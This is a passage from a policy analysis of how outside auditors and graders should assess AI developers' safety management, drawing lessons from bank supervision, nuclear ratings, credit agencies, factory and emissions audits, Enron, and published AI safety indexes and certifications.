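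Supervisors can also see a problem clearly and still not lower the grade. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's review found that supervisors had rated its management satisfactory from 2017 to 2021 despite repeatedly noting weak risk management. By the time the bank failed, they had downgraded it, and it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to gather more evidence before acting. A bank downgraded from 2 to 3 loses its legal status as "well managed" and faces limits on expansion, so a cautious supervisor is most likely to hesitate at that step. Outsiders could not challenge the rating because it was confidential.

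American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, spend weeks at a site and rate it from 1 to 5. INPO doesn't publish the ratings, but it shares them with other members' chief executives at private meetings. The companies have a strong interest in each other's performance because an accident at one plant could turn regulators or the public against all of them. Their mutual insurer also considers the ratings.

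Peer pressure from INPO was not always enough to force a change without a regulator that could close the plant. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's chief executive soon left.

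The safety record of American nuclear plants has improved greatly since 1979, but regulation, training and equipment also changed, so it is impossible to say how much INPO's ratings contributed. INPO depends on funding from the companies it rates, and confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to check whether this affects its judgements.

The regulator used to publish its own grades. It rated plants from 1 to 3 in areas such as operations and maintenance, and critics complained that the grades were subjective and inconsistent. It suspended the grades in 1998 and later replaced them with colour-coded results based on measured indicators and specific inspection findings. The new results are easier to defend, but almost all the indicators are green, the best colour, so they show little about how plants differ.

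The nuclear industry thus keeps its candid ratings confidential, while its public ratings hardly vary. AI auditors will face much the same choice. A confidential grade can prompt a board to act, and staff may speak more freely if their words won't affect the share price. But customers can't use a grade they can't see, and a regulator needs access to it in case the board does nothing.

### The clean audit opinion

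The standard opinion on a company's accounts is close to pass/fail. Auditors can give a clean opinion, a qualified one that makes an exception for a particular problem, or an adverse one, or they can decline to give one. Large listed companies almost always receive a clean opinion. Those in the United States must file accounts with a clean opinion, so they have to correct their figures until the auditor is satisfied.

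Audits can therefore be useful even when nearly every company passes, because the auditor may have forced large corrections before anyone outside saw the accounts. Similarly, San Diego restaurants might get A's because they clean up before the inspector arrives, but customers can't tell whether an A reflects a clean kitchen or a lenient inspector. Investors at least get the corrected accounts along with the auditor's opinion. An AI developer's customers may see only the certificate, which won't show whether the auditor had the developer fix ten serious faults or never looked for them.

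Financial auditors can already give a middle grade by issuing a clean opinion with a warning of substantial doubt about whether the company will survive the next year. Investors and lenders take this warning seriously because it is uncommon and has a defined meaning. Managers have a reason to resist it because it can threaten the company, much as restaurants resist a B.

Regulators have tried to make the rest of the opinion more informative. Since 2013, auditors of large British companies have had to describe the main risks they considered and how they dealt with them, and American rules have included a similar requirement since 2019. The accounting firm KPMG went further in its 2013 report on the engine maker Rolls-Royce by describing how cautious or optimistic it found some of the company's estimates. In effect, KPMG rated individual judgements in bands within an overall pass.

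Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson found no sign that British investors learned much from the risks described in the longer reports, mainly because companies had already disclosed most of those risks. Outsiders know much less about how AI developers manage safety than investors know about a listed company's finances, so similar explanations could be more useful in an AI audit. The auditor would need to report what it found, since a list of the risks it considered could be the same for every developer.

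## Records from auditors paid by those they check

In most fields with outside auditors, the audited companies choose and pay them. Records of these audits are plentiful, but the arrangement's effect can't be measured where every auditor works under it. The useful records come from places where conditions varied. One rating agency changed who paid it, some factories paid for audits that their customers usually bought, and some garages had more competitors nearby than others.

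### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, from AAA at the top to D for default. Investors used to pay for the ratings. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and its main rival, Standard & Poor's (S&P), followed in July 1974. For the four years in between, issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P to rate the same bonds. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings before and after S&P's change.

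Before the change, S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. Afterwards S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category, and the gap disappeared. Healthier company finances can't explain the rise, because they would have raised Moody's ratings too. Jiang and colleagues found the rise only among bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. The higher ratings lowered the cost of borrowing by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year at 1974 prices.

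Both agencies rated these bonds throughout, so issuers were not simply choosing the more lenient one. The study is therefore fairly good evidence about the effect of issuer payment, separate from the effect of letting issuers choose their agency. It is weaker evidence that the ratings got worse, since S&P may have been too harsh before, and an agency under contract to an issuer may see confidential information. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) supports this more favourable reading. After agencies adopted issuer payment, their ratings predicted default more accurately and in a more timely way, relative to the ratings of agencies that investors paid.

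Evidence from India points the other way. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* uses data on what issuers there paid rating agencies for other services. Agencies that sold an issuer these services rated it higher than agencies that did not, yet such issuers defaulted more often. Both effects grew with the amount paid. If the higher ratings had merely reflected better knowledge of these customers, the customers should not have defaulted more often.

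*Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compares Moody's with Rapid Ratings, which is paid by subscribers. Moody's ratings were steadier but slower to pick up default risk, even after allowing for Moody's reluctance to change ratings often, and Rapid Ratings ranked borrowers more accurately. The two agencies may also differ in methods and staff, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who pays.

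Investors also have their own interests. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which the client's position biased participants' ratings, although less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. A business that has built its products on one developer's model might likewise want that developer to get a good safety grade.

### Mortgage securities before 2008

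The mortgage securities of the 2000s are the best-known failure of ratings paid for by issuers. Banks bundled thousands of home loans and divided the income into layers. The top layers were paid first, so they could get a AAA rating even if many of the loans were poor. A few large banks arranged most of these deals, and each could take its next deal to another rating agency. The banks also knew enough about the agencies' models to adjust a bundle until as much of it as possible just qualified for the top rating.

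According to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's rated about 30 mortgage securities AAA every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them. Treasury & Risk's *Big spenders rank higher* (2011) reports a study of Moody's data in which 1.8% of A-rated corporate bonds defaulted, compared with 27.2% of A-rated securities backed by mortgages and other loans. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) notes that S&P and Moody's later settled with the US government over their inflated ratings of mortgage securities.

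Payment was only part of the problem. The agencies' models relied on data from years when house prices had mostly risen, and badly underestimated the chance of a nationwide fall. An agency paid by investors could have made the same mistake.

The episode is also a warning about banded ratings. The agencies' scale had about 20 steps, but that gave little protection because the profit on a deal depended on how much of it got the top rating. The same letter also meant very different things for a corporate bond and a mortgage security. An AI auditor could repeat this mistake by using one scale for both a familiar chatbot and a new kind of autonomous system with no record of failures to learn from.

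### Factories that pay for their own audits

Clothing, toy and electronics brands set standards for their suppliers on matters such as child labour, wages and fire safety, and hire auditing firms to check that the suppliers meet them. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing firm between 2004 and 2009. The brand usually paid for the audit, but sometimes the factory or an intermediary did. Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory over time and found that auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or intermediary paid, or roughly half a violation out of an average of 6.5.

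The brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so most factories had no chance to shop for a lenient auditor. The comparison therefore comes close to isolating the effect of who pays. The brands did not assign payment at random, but Short and colleagues found no sign in their interviews that a factory's attitude or past violations affected who paid.

The 8% difference is small compared with the 81% drop in false reports under the new rules in the Gujarat trial. This contrast fits the view that payment does less harm when the auditee can't choose the auditor, though the two figures measure different things and the Gujarat auditors also faced back-checks.

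The audit team's make-up mattered about as much as who paid. Teams with a member who had visited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations, and all-female teams reported 6% more than all-male ones. Teams reported about one more violation when their best-trained member had taken nine of the firm's courses rather than two. Anyone comparing AI audits should therefore want to know who did the work as well as who paid for it.

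The main weakness of these records is that they show reported violations rather than actual ones, because nobody repeated the audits. They also count a locked emergency exit and a poorly stocked first-aid box as one violation each. In 2012, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan to a respected labour standard a few weeks before a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked exits and barred windows. An average count doesn't show whether the violations missing from a report are trivial or fatal, and that distinction matters most in AI.

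Outside auditors can also miss problems because they cut corners, even if they aren't trying to please the factory. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, studied an apparel brand that used both its own staff and outside firms to audit suppliers. The brand's staff recorded more violations, although most people would consider them less independent. They didn't work for the factories, and the brand wanted to know about problems that could damage its name. Outside firms did better in markets where the brand's staff also audited, perhaps because the brand could compare the two sets of reports.

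### Garages with competitors nearby

A fixed fee does little to make a tester independent if the tester can sell the customer something else. New York State requires car owners to have their emissions tested and licenses private garages to do it. The state sets the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a garage earns the same for a pass as for a fail. But failing a car makes its owner 11% less likely to return the next year, and the owner of one popular model might spend $2,200 a year on servicing and repairs. At a typical gross margin of 50%, the garage's profit on that work is 40 to 100 times the test fee.

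*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Each extra competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, this means that about one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. The first competitor had roughly three times this effect.

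Garages cluster in cities, where cars and drivers may differ, so Bennett and colleagues looked for signs that competition was really the cause. They found several:

- Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby.
- Competition had no clear effect on results for luxury cars, whose owners rarely switch garages.
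- The effect was large for cars built before 2001 and close to zero for newer ones, which have to meet a stricter rule that makes their test harder to cheat.
- Garages in their first year responded about four times as strongly as established ones.

Every car owner in these data both chose and paid the tester, but some could go elsewhere more easily than others. The study therefore isolates the effect of competition for customers. It doesn't measure all the leniency that customer choice produces, because a garage with no rival within two blocks may have several a mile away. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that 20% to 50% of cars that should fail pass fraudulently.

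Tougher standards don't solve this problem by themselves. *Discretion and manipulation by experts* (Pierce and Snyder) reports that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the change took effect. Regulators who raise the pass mark for AI safety management could see a similar jump in scores with no change in safety.

The results for new garages are a bad sign for AI, where most specialist auditors are young organisations that need their first few clients. Competition did much less harm in tests of older cars, where testers had little room to manipulate the result. This suggests another reason for AI auditors to prefer specific checks to broad judgements where they can.

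### Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron from the mid-1980s until Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron had hidden large debts and losses in partnerships that it kept off its accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal audit, and many of Enron's accountants had once worked for Andersen.

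In February 2001 senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's technical experts, objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained, and Andersen took him off the work. Enron could thus influence who checked its accounts without changing audit firms.

After regulators began investigating, Andersen staff destroyed large numbers of Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing listed companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing remained of the firm.

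People have blamed Enron's consulting fees, its power over Andersen's staff, the long relationship and the jobs for former colleagues. All of these were present at once, so we can't tell from this case which mattered. But the case does show that a client can provide a small share of a firm's revenue and still have great influence over it. Enron's $52 million was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it mattered far more to the Houston office and to the partner in charge.

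Andersen was not clearly worse than its competitors, either. Eisenberg and Macey compared about 1,000 large companies from 1997 to 2001 and found that Andersen's clients had to correct their published accounts no more often than clients of the other large firms. Andersen may have been unlucky, or all five firms may have been too lenient.

In 2002, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam tested whether higher consulting fees made auditors slower to warn that a client might fail. They studied more than 1,100 American companies in financial trouble, some of which had received a first warning from their auditors of substantial doubt about their survival. They found no link between these warnings and consulting fees, audit fees or the total, and concluded that auditors' fear of lawsuits and lost reputation outweighed the money.

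This result is reassuring about the size of fees, but it is little evidence about who should pay them. All the companies in the sample paid their own auditors, so the study had no auditors paid by someone else for comparison. Withholding a warning is also an unusually risky favour to a client, because if the company fails within a year, everyone can see that the auditor gave no warning, and investors may sue. By contrast, an AI auditor that overlooks weak protection of model weights may never be found out.

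The Indian rating agencies, by contrast, seemed to give clients higher ratings for buying other services. The difference may partly be because a slightly inflated rating is harder to expose than a failure to warn about a company that then goes bankrupt.

### Rotation, fee limits and oversight

*The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, a Harvard Business School summary of a review by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, reports that outside monitors tend to be more lenient when they are paid directly by the company, have a long relationship with it, can sell it other services, face more competition, or lack training. Rotation, fee limits and oversight each address only some of these conditions.

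Rotation limits how long an auditor can stay with a client. It is meant to prevent friendships and stale habits, and it reduces the future fees an auditor would lose by reporting a fault. American rules require the lead partner on an audit to step aside after five years, while European Union rules generally require listed companies to change audit firms after ten, with extensions in some cases.

Changing the individual auditors seems to help somewhat. Lennox, Wu and Zhang studied compulsory partner rotation in China and found that auditors made more corrections to clients' accounts in a departing partner's last year and a new partner's first. A partner may be more careful when a successor will soon look through the files. Palmarozzo found that changing the audit firm brought a benefit beyond that of changing individual auditors.

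But a new firm has to learn how the client works. In Italy, which has long required listed companies to change audit firms, Cameran and colleagues found that the quality of accounts was lower in the first years after a change. Frontier AI developers are at least as hard to understand, and with only two or three qualified firms, a replaced auditor could expect to return before long. Under rotation, the auditee also still chooses the next auditor. Auditors in Gujarat were falsifying readings even though the state already had a three-year limit.

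Fee limits are meant to keep an auditor from depending on one client or selling it too many other services. The European Union caps fees for permitted consulting for an audit client at 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years, and the United States has banned many kinds of consulting for audit clients since 2002. The American and Indian studies give mixed evidence for such limits, but the emissions tests suggest that sales of other services can matter far more than the fee for the test.

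Under oversight, clients still pay their auditors, but a separate body checks the auditors' work. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects a selection of audits at the largest firms every year and at smaller ones at least every three years. Levies on listed companies and brokers provide most of its budget, so the audit firms don't choose or pay their inspector. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI.

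Lamoreaux compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Some governments let the PCAOB inspect these auditors, and others, including China's, long refused. Auditors open to inspection issued more warnings about clients' survival and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Auditors in the two groups of countries had not differed in this way before inspections began. Simply comparing audits before and after the PCAOB was created would be misleading, because the same law changed much else, such as giving a committee of independent directors the job of hiring the auditor.

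The countries that admitted inspectors may have been changing in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than a randomised trial's. But it is encouraging, because the companies in both groups still paid their auditors. Oversight may therefore improve audits even where changing who pays is impractical.

Inspections also have to be unpredictable. The accounting firm KPMG hired staff from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, which let KPMG revise the files before the inspections. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Such leaks would be hard to prevent in AI, which has so few specialists that auditors, developers and any future inspectorate will often hire from one another.

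### How closely these fields resemble frontier AI

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) treats the selection, payment and rotation of auditors as separate choices in designing an audit system. Few of the records separate the three as clearly.

| Study | What it isolates | Main difference from frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, bonds | Mostly payment | Many issuers, and defaults eventually expose bad ratings |
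| Short and colleagues, factories | Mostly payment | Powerful buyers control the audits |
| Bennett and colleagues, car emissions | Competition for customers | A quick, standard test of millions of similar products |
| Cornaggia and Cornaggia, two rating agencies | Neither payment nor selection | Many borrowers on which to test the ratings |
| DeFond and colleagues, company audits | Neither; only the size of fees | Bankruptcies expose missing warnings within about a year |
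| Lamoreaux, foreign auditors | Neither; mostly oversight | Detailed accounting standards and an established inspector |

None of these studies isolates selection while someone other than the auditee pays, which is the arrangement closest to METR's planned work at Anthropic.

The rating of mortgage securities is probably the closest match to frontier AI auditing, although no study of it here isolates a single cause. A few large clients brought repeated business to a few raters, the products were new and complicated, and the worst errors stayed hidden for years before appearing all at once. But the rating agencies also had thousands of other clients, whereas a specialist AI auditor would have only a handful.

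Because there are few auditors, a developer may have only one qualified auditor to choose from. It then can't shop around, but it may be able to postpone the audit or narrow its scope. Once there is a second auditor, the developer can threaten to switch. In the emissions data, the first nearby competitor had the largest effect, so a market with two AI auditors could already have much of the problem. New auditors would still be welcome for their skills and methods if someone other than the developer assigned the work.

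The effect sizes are the findings that apply least well to AI audits. An 8% fall in reported violations, or a difference of a fifth of a rating category, is an average over thousands of mostly minor cases. With half a dozen developers, the harm would depend on whether an auditor was lenient about one serious fault at one company. Public attention might make an AI auditor more careful than a garage or a factory inspector, but journalists can't see evidence that the auditor chose not to mention.

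The supply-chain records suggest that the auditor might instead be hired by someone who is harmed by a company's failures and has power over the company. A clothing brand suffers when its supplier's factory burns down, and it can refuse to buy from a supplier that turns away the brand's auditors. Few customers have that much power over a frontier AI developer, but a government that buys AI systems or an insurer that covers their failures might.

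## Published grades and certificates for AI developers

Two kinds of organization publicly assess how AI developers manage safety. Nonprofits grade developers without being hired by them, but see little beyond what the developers publish or choose to tell them. Certification bodies and other hired reviewers can read internal records and interview staff, but they lack independence because the developer normally chooses and pays them.

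### Grades from public evidence

Much of the grading concerns safety frameworks, the policies in which developers explain how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, proposed an early scale in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), when only four companies had published a framework. The rubric has seven criteria and 21 indicators that make them more specific.

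| Question about the framework | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Would it keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? | Credibility, robustness |
| Is the company likely to follow it? | Feasibility, compliance, empowerment of the staff responsible |
| Can outsiders check? | Transparency, external scrutiny |

To grade robustness, for example, a grader would check whether the framework has safety margins, more than one method of catching each risk, stress tests and regular revisions. Each criterion gets one of six grades from A to F. An A means further improvement would be marginal, and an F means almost every part needs work. The grades could come from a survey of independent experts (ideally more than 20), from a Delphi study, in which experts grade, discuss their reasons and grade again, or from auditors with access to confidential information. The rubric was published with grades only for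 hypothetical frameworks, so it provides no data on whether real graders would agree. According to the paper, graders may find the middle grades hard to tell apart.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, publishes the index twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine developers under 37 indicators in six domains. Most of the evidence came from company documents, news reports and benchmark results, and the rest came from a survey that five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts chosen by the institute graded the domains they knew about, and each could weight the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

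| Developer | Average score | Overall grade | Grade in weakest domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The scores follow the American grade-point system, in which a C+ starts at 2.3 and a C at 2.0. Five of the nine averages lie within 0.05 of a cut-off. OpenAI scored 2.31, a C+, in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), but fell below the C+ cut-off in 2026 with 2.28. The 2026 report gives the grade as a C+ in the text and a C in the table. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the C.

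The institute admits that it has to assume official company reports are truthful. It also can't assess some critical practices, such as how much developers invest in protecting model weights, because developers rarely disclose them. Its reviewers have less access than an auditor would have even at the lowest assurance level. Some of the indicators also reflect the institute's own interests. Developers get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement it organised, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe. A developer could lose marks for disagreeing with that policy even if it manages its risks well.

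In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed only the frameworks themselves, for twelve developers. They did the work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. They scored each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Stating that the company "may" do something earns a lower score than stating that it will.

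Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best existing answer to every criterion would still score only 54%, so a pass mark of 60% would fail it and every existing framework. Five 20-point bands would be only slightly more informative, with five developers getting a D and seven an E. Percentages are more useful here because they show progress at the bottom of a demanding scale, where every framework currently sits.

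Percentage scores also make tiny differences look meaningful. Meta's framework scored 21% and Google DeepMind's 20%. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising one from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 percentage points to the total, so three such changes could put Google DeepMind ahead.

### How far the graders agree

The Future of Life Institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers agreed. Reviewers sometimes interpreted the same evidence differently. When a company had published almost nothing about whistleblowing, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there.

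Such differences can change a company's grade. If three reviewers graded each domain, a mark one step lower from one reviewer in a single domain would have reduced Google DeepMind's average from 2.01 to about 1.99 and its grade from C to C-.

At SaferAI, one researcher scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed everything, and the team revised the scores until little disagreement remained. This should make the scoring more consistent, but readers can't tell from the final scores how often two people working separately would have agreed. Stelling and colleagues publish the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can see which ones they disagree with. The framework of G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%, and SaferAI had helped to write it. Stelling and colleagues disclose this conflict of interest, and sceptical readers can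 use the published reasoning to check whether it led to generous marks.

A rough test of agreement is possible because both organisations graded the frameworks of the same five developers.

| Developer | SaferAI's score for its framework, 2025 | Future of Life Institute's grade for its framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
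| xAI | 16% | D |

These five developers form ten pairs, and the two graders put nine of the pairs in the same order. The exception is Meta and Google DeepMind, which are only a point apart on SaferAI's scale. But the graders were not independent of each other, since the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence. Several developers also updated their frameworks between the two assessments.

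The graders agree much less about how high developers should score than about their order. A B- suggests decent work with room for improvement, while 34% would be a clear fail in most exams. SaferAI deliberately measured frameworks against what industries with decades of practice would expect, so its low scores don't contradict the institute's higher grades. But graders who rank developers in the same order can still disagree completely about which should pass. A pass/fail result therefore needs a standard that the field has not yet agreed on.

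### Certificates and compliance reviews

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It requires the organisation to have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, choose suitable controls, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. A certification body first examines the documents and then checks whether staff follow them. It classes each failure to meet a requirement, called a nonconformity, as major or minor.

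A major nonconformity is a failure that casts doubt on whether the management system can work as intended, such as nobody carrying out the risk assessments that the policy requires. The organisation must correct it and the auditor must verify the correction before the certificate can be issued. For a minor nonconformity, the organisation only needs an acceptable plan to correct it. The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

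The auditor grades individual faults, but the public sees only that the organisation passed. An organisation with a dozen minor nonconformities and a plan to correct each one gets the same certificate as an organisation with none. The organisation also chooses and pays the certification body. National accreditation bodies check the certifiers' work, and the rules forbid certifiers to sell a client advice on the management system they certify. This ban removes one of the conflicts of interest found among the emissions testers and rating agencies.

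Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The certificate is reasonable evidence that somebody at the company is responsible for AI risks, that staff assess them by a regular procedure, and that the company looks for its own mistakes. It is weak evidence that the risk of a catastrophe is acceptably low. The standard applies to any organisation that develops or uses AI, including a shop with a customer service chatbot, and has no thresholds for dangerous capabilities such as helping to build a biological weapon. The organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and defines the certificate's scope, which may leave out internal research models. An auditor can confirm that a developer assessed the risk of losing control of a model, but the developer can keep its certificate even if most outside experts would find its conclusion reckless.

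In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Aidan Homewood and colleagues propose reviews that address catastrophic risk more directly, because they test whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Accounting firms know how to run such a review but know little about frontier AI, while specialist evaluators such as METR understand frontier AI but know little about running compliance reviews. Homewood and colleagues suggest that the two could work together, though the developer would still hire them.

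The reviewer could measure compliance in several ways:

- It could grade each commitment directly, either as pass or fail or as compliant, partially compliant or noncompliant. This is cheap and easy to understand, but vague commitments leave a lot to the reviewer's judgement.
- It could break each commitment into specific controls and mark each one yes or no. A promise to keep a safety argument accurate after release might become two named monitors, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after every release.
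- It could rate the maturity of each process on five levels, from "reactive" to "optimized", and compare it with a target, often the third level. A process that reaches its target counts as compliant, so this finer scale also ends in a pass or fail.

Under the second method, the reviewer tests a random selection of controls, which can miss serious faults. If 4 of 40 controls don't work and the reviewer tests 10, there is a 30% chance that the selection includes none of the four. The reviewer should therefore always test controls that could prevent a catastrophe, such as the approval needed to release a dangerous model.

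Compliance reviews favour developers that promise little, whereas SaferAI's scoring credits firm promises without checking whether developers keep them. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document for test results, although its framework had committed the company to sharing those results. The two kinds of assessment work much better together, because "fully compliant" means more for a framework that scores 34% than for one that scores 8%.

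In the least ambitious version that Homewood and colleagues describe, the company would tell the public only that a review had taken place. This announcement is nearly worthless to outsiders, since a developer could make it after a disastrous review. In the most thorough version, the company would publish a summary report, give detailed results privately to key stakeholders, and delay certain actions until it complied in key areas.

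### Averages and floor rules

These schemes differ in how they treat a serious weakness, which can matter more than how many grades they use. Suppose an auditor scores a developer at 85 for governance, 80 for testing, 35 for protecting model weights and 80 for handling incidents. With a pass mark of 60 and five 20-point bands, the result depends on how the scheme combines the four scores.

| Rule | Combined score | Five bands | Pass line at 60 |
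|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 70 | B | Pass |
| Average with the weakest area counted twice | 63 | B | Pass |
| Multiply the four scores and take the fourth root | 66 | B | Pass |
| At most one band above the weakest area | – | C | Fail |
| Weakest area sets the result | 35 | D | Fail |

Adding more bands to the plain average wouldn't help. With ten bands, the developer would be in the third from the top, and its grade still wouldn't show that a thief could probably steal its models. A developer with 70 in every area would get the same result. Changing the weights wouldn't help much either, because this developer would fail only if model security counted for more than 46% of the total.

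*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* recommends against a single overall grade for this reason. A framework with an F for credibility and robustness would not deserve praise, it argues, even with an A for everything else. If an A is worth 100 and an F is worth 0, that framework averages 71, which is again a B and a pass. According to the paper, readers will probably average the grades in their heads anyway, so graders might multiply the scores for its three categories instead. Multiplying gives this framework a zero, but it barely changes the result in the four-area example, because a score of 35 is bad but not close to zero.

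The published indexes use averages, while certification works like a floor rule, since one uncorrected major nonconformity blocks the certificate regardless of the other results. If the Future of Life Institute let the weakest domain set the overall grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would drop to a D+, Google DeepMind to a D and the other six developers to an F. For most of the developers, existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, is the weakest or joint-weakest domain. Under SaferAI's scoring, a floor rule would put OpenAI in first place instead of Anthropic, because OpenAI's weakest dimension scored 28% and Anthropic's 21%, both for analysing risks.

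An average can also hide changes from a board that follows only the overall grade. Anthropic's overall score fell only from 2.67 to 2.66 between the last two editions of the index, but its grade changed in all six domains. Risk assessment fell from a B to a C+ and information sharing from an A- to a B+, while the other four rose.

A floor rule has its own drawbacks. It doesn't distinguish Meta, which has published a fairly detailed framework, from Mistral, which has published none. It is also more sensitive to measurement error than an average. Suppose a developer's true score is 65 in each of four areas, and the auditor's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The average then has a standard deviation of only 2.5 points, so if the developer needs an average of 60 to pass, it has about a 2% chance of wrongly failing. If it needs 60 in every area, it has about a 16%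 chance of falling short in each one and about a 50% chance of falling short in at least one (1 − 0.84⁴).

Separate cut-offs solve most of this problem. The auditor could require an average of 60 and at least 50 in each essential area. The developer with 65 everywhere would then wrongly fail less than 3% of the time, and the one with 35 for model security would almost never pass. Publishing the area scores would still make sense, so that one serious fault doesn't look like failure in everything, as it did at Caversham Primary School.

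Someone also has to decide which areas are essential. Protection of model weights and the power to stop a dangerous release are strong candidates, since good work elsewhere can't make up for the lack of either. If the list includes everything that anyone considers important, almost every developer will fail, and readers will learn as little from the result as they do from San Diego's restaurant grades.

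### Effects on conduct and links to incidents

Grades seem to have made developers disclose more. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five companies had answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time. But companies earn credit in the index for answering, so it is an easy way to improve a grade. The effect may not last, since xAI did not answer the 2026 survey.

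The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic index of how much developers disclose about their models, shows a similar pattern. Its average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, largely because developers gave the researchers new information during grading. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average fell back to 40 in 2025. But the researchers had added new indicators and graded several companies for the first time, so the fall may partly reflect a different test, as the rise in Los Angeles restaurant scores did.

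There is much less evidence that grades make developers safer. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the latest AI Safety Index, partly because it published a more detailed framework. Meta may have done so to get a better grade, but legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union are at least as good an explanation. The Future of Life Institute notes that five developers published or updated frameworks as those deadlines approached.

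According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Public grading did not prevent this, and the average grades hardly reflected it. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from a C+ to a B-, although one reviewer wrote that the company's retreat from its pledge had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry. Other parts of the framework may have improved enough to justify the higher grade. But a developer that looked only at its grade would have learned that it could drop an important commitment without lowering that grade.

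It is harder to test whether grades predict incidents. The 2026 index includes past safety incidents among its indicators, so they already affect the grades. Developers with more users will also have more incidents, and transparent ones will report more of them, which could make a well-graded company look worse than a secretive one. A fair test would remove the past-incident indicator from the grades, compare them with later incidents, and adjust for how widely people use each developer's models.

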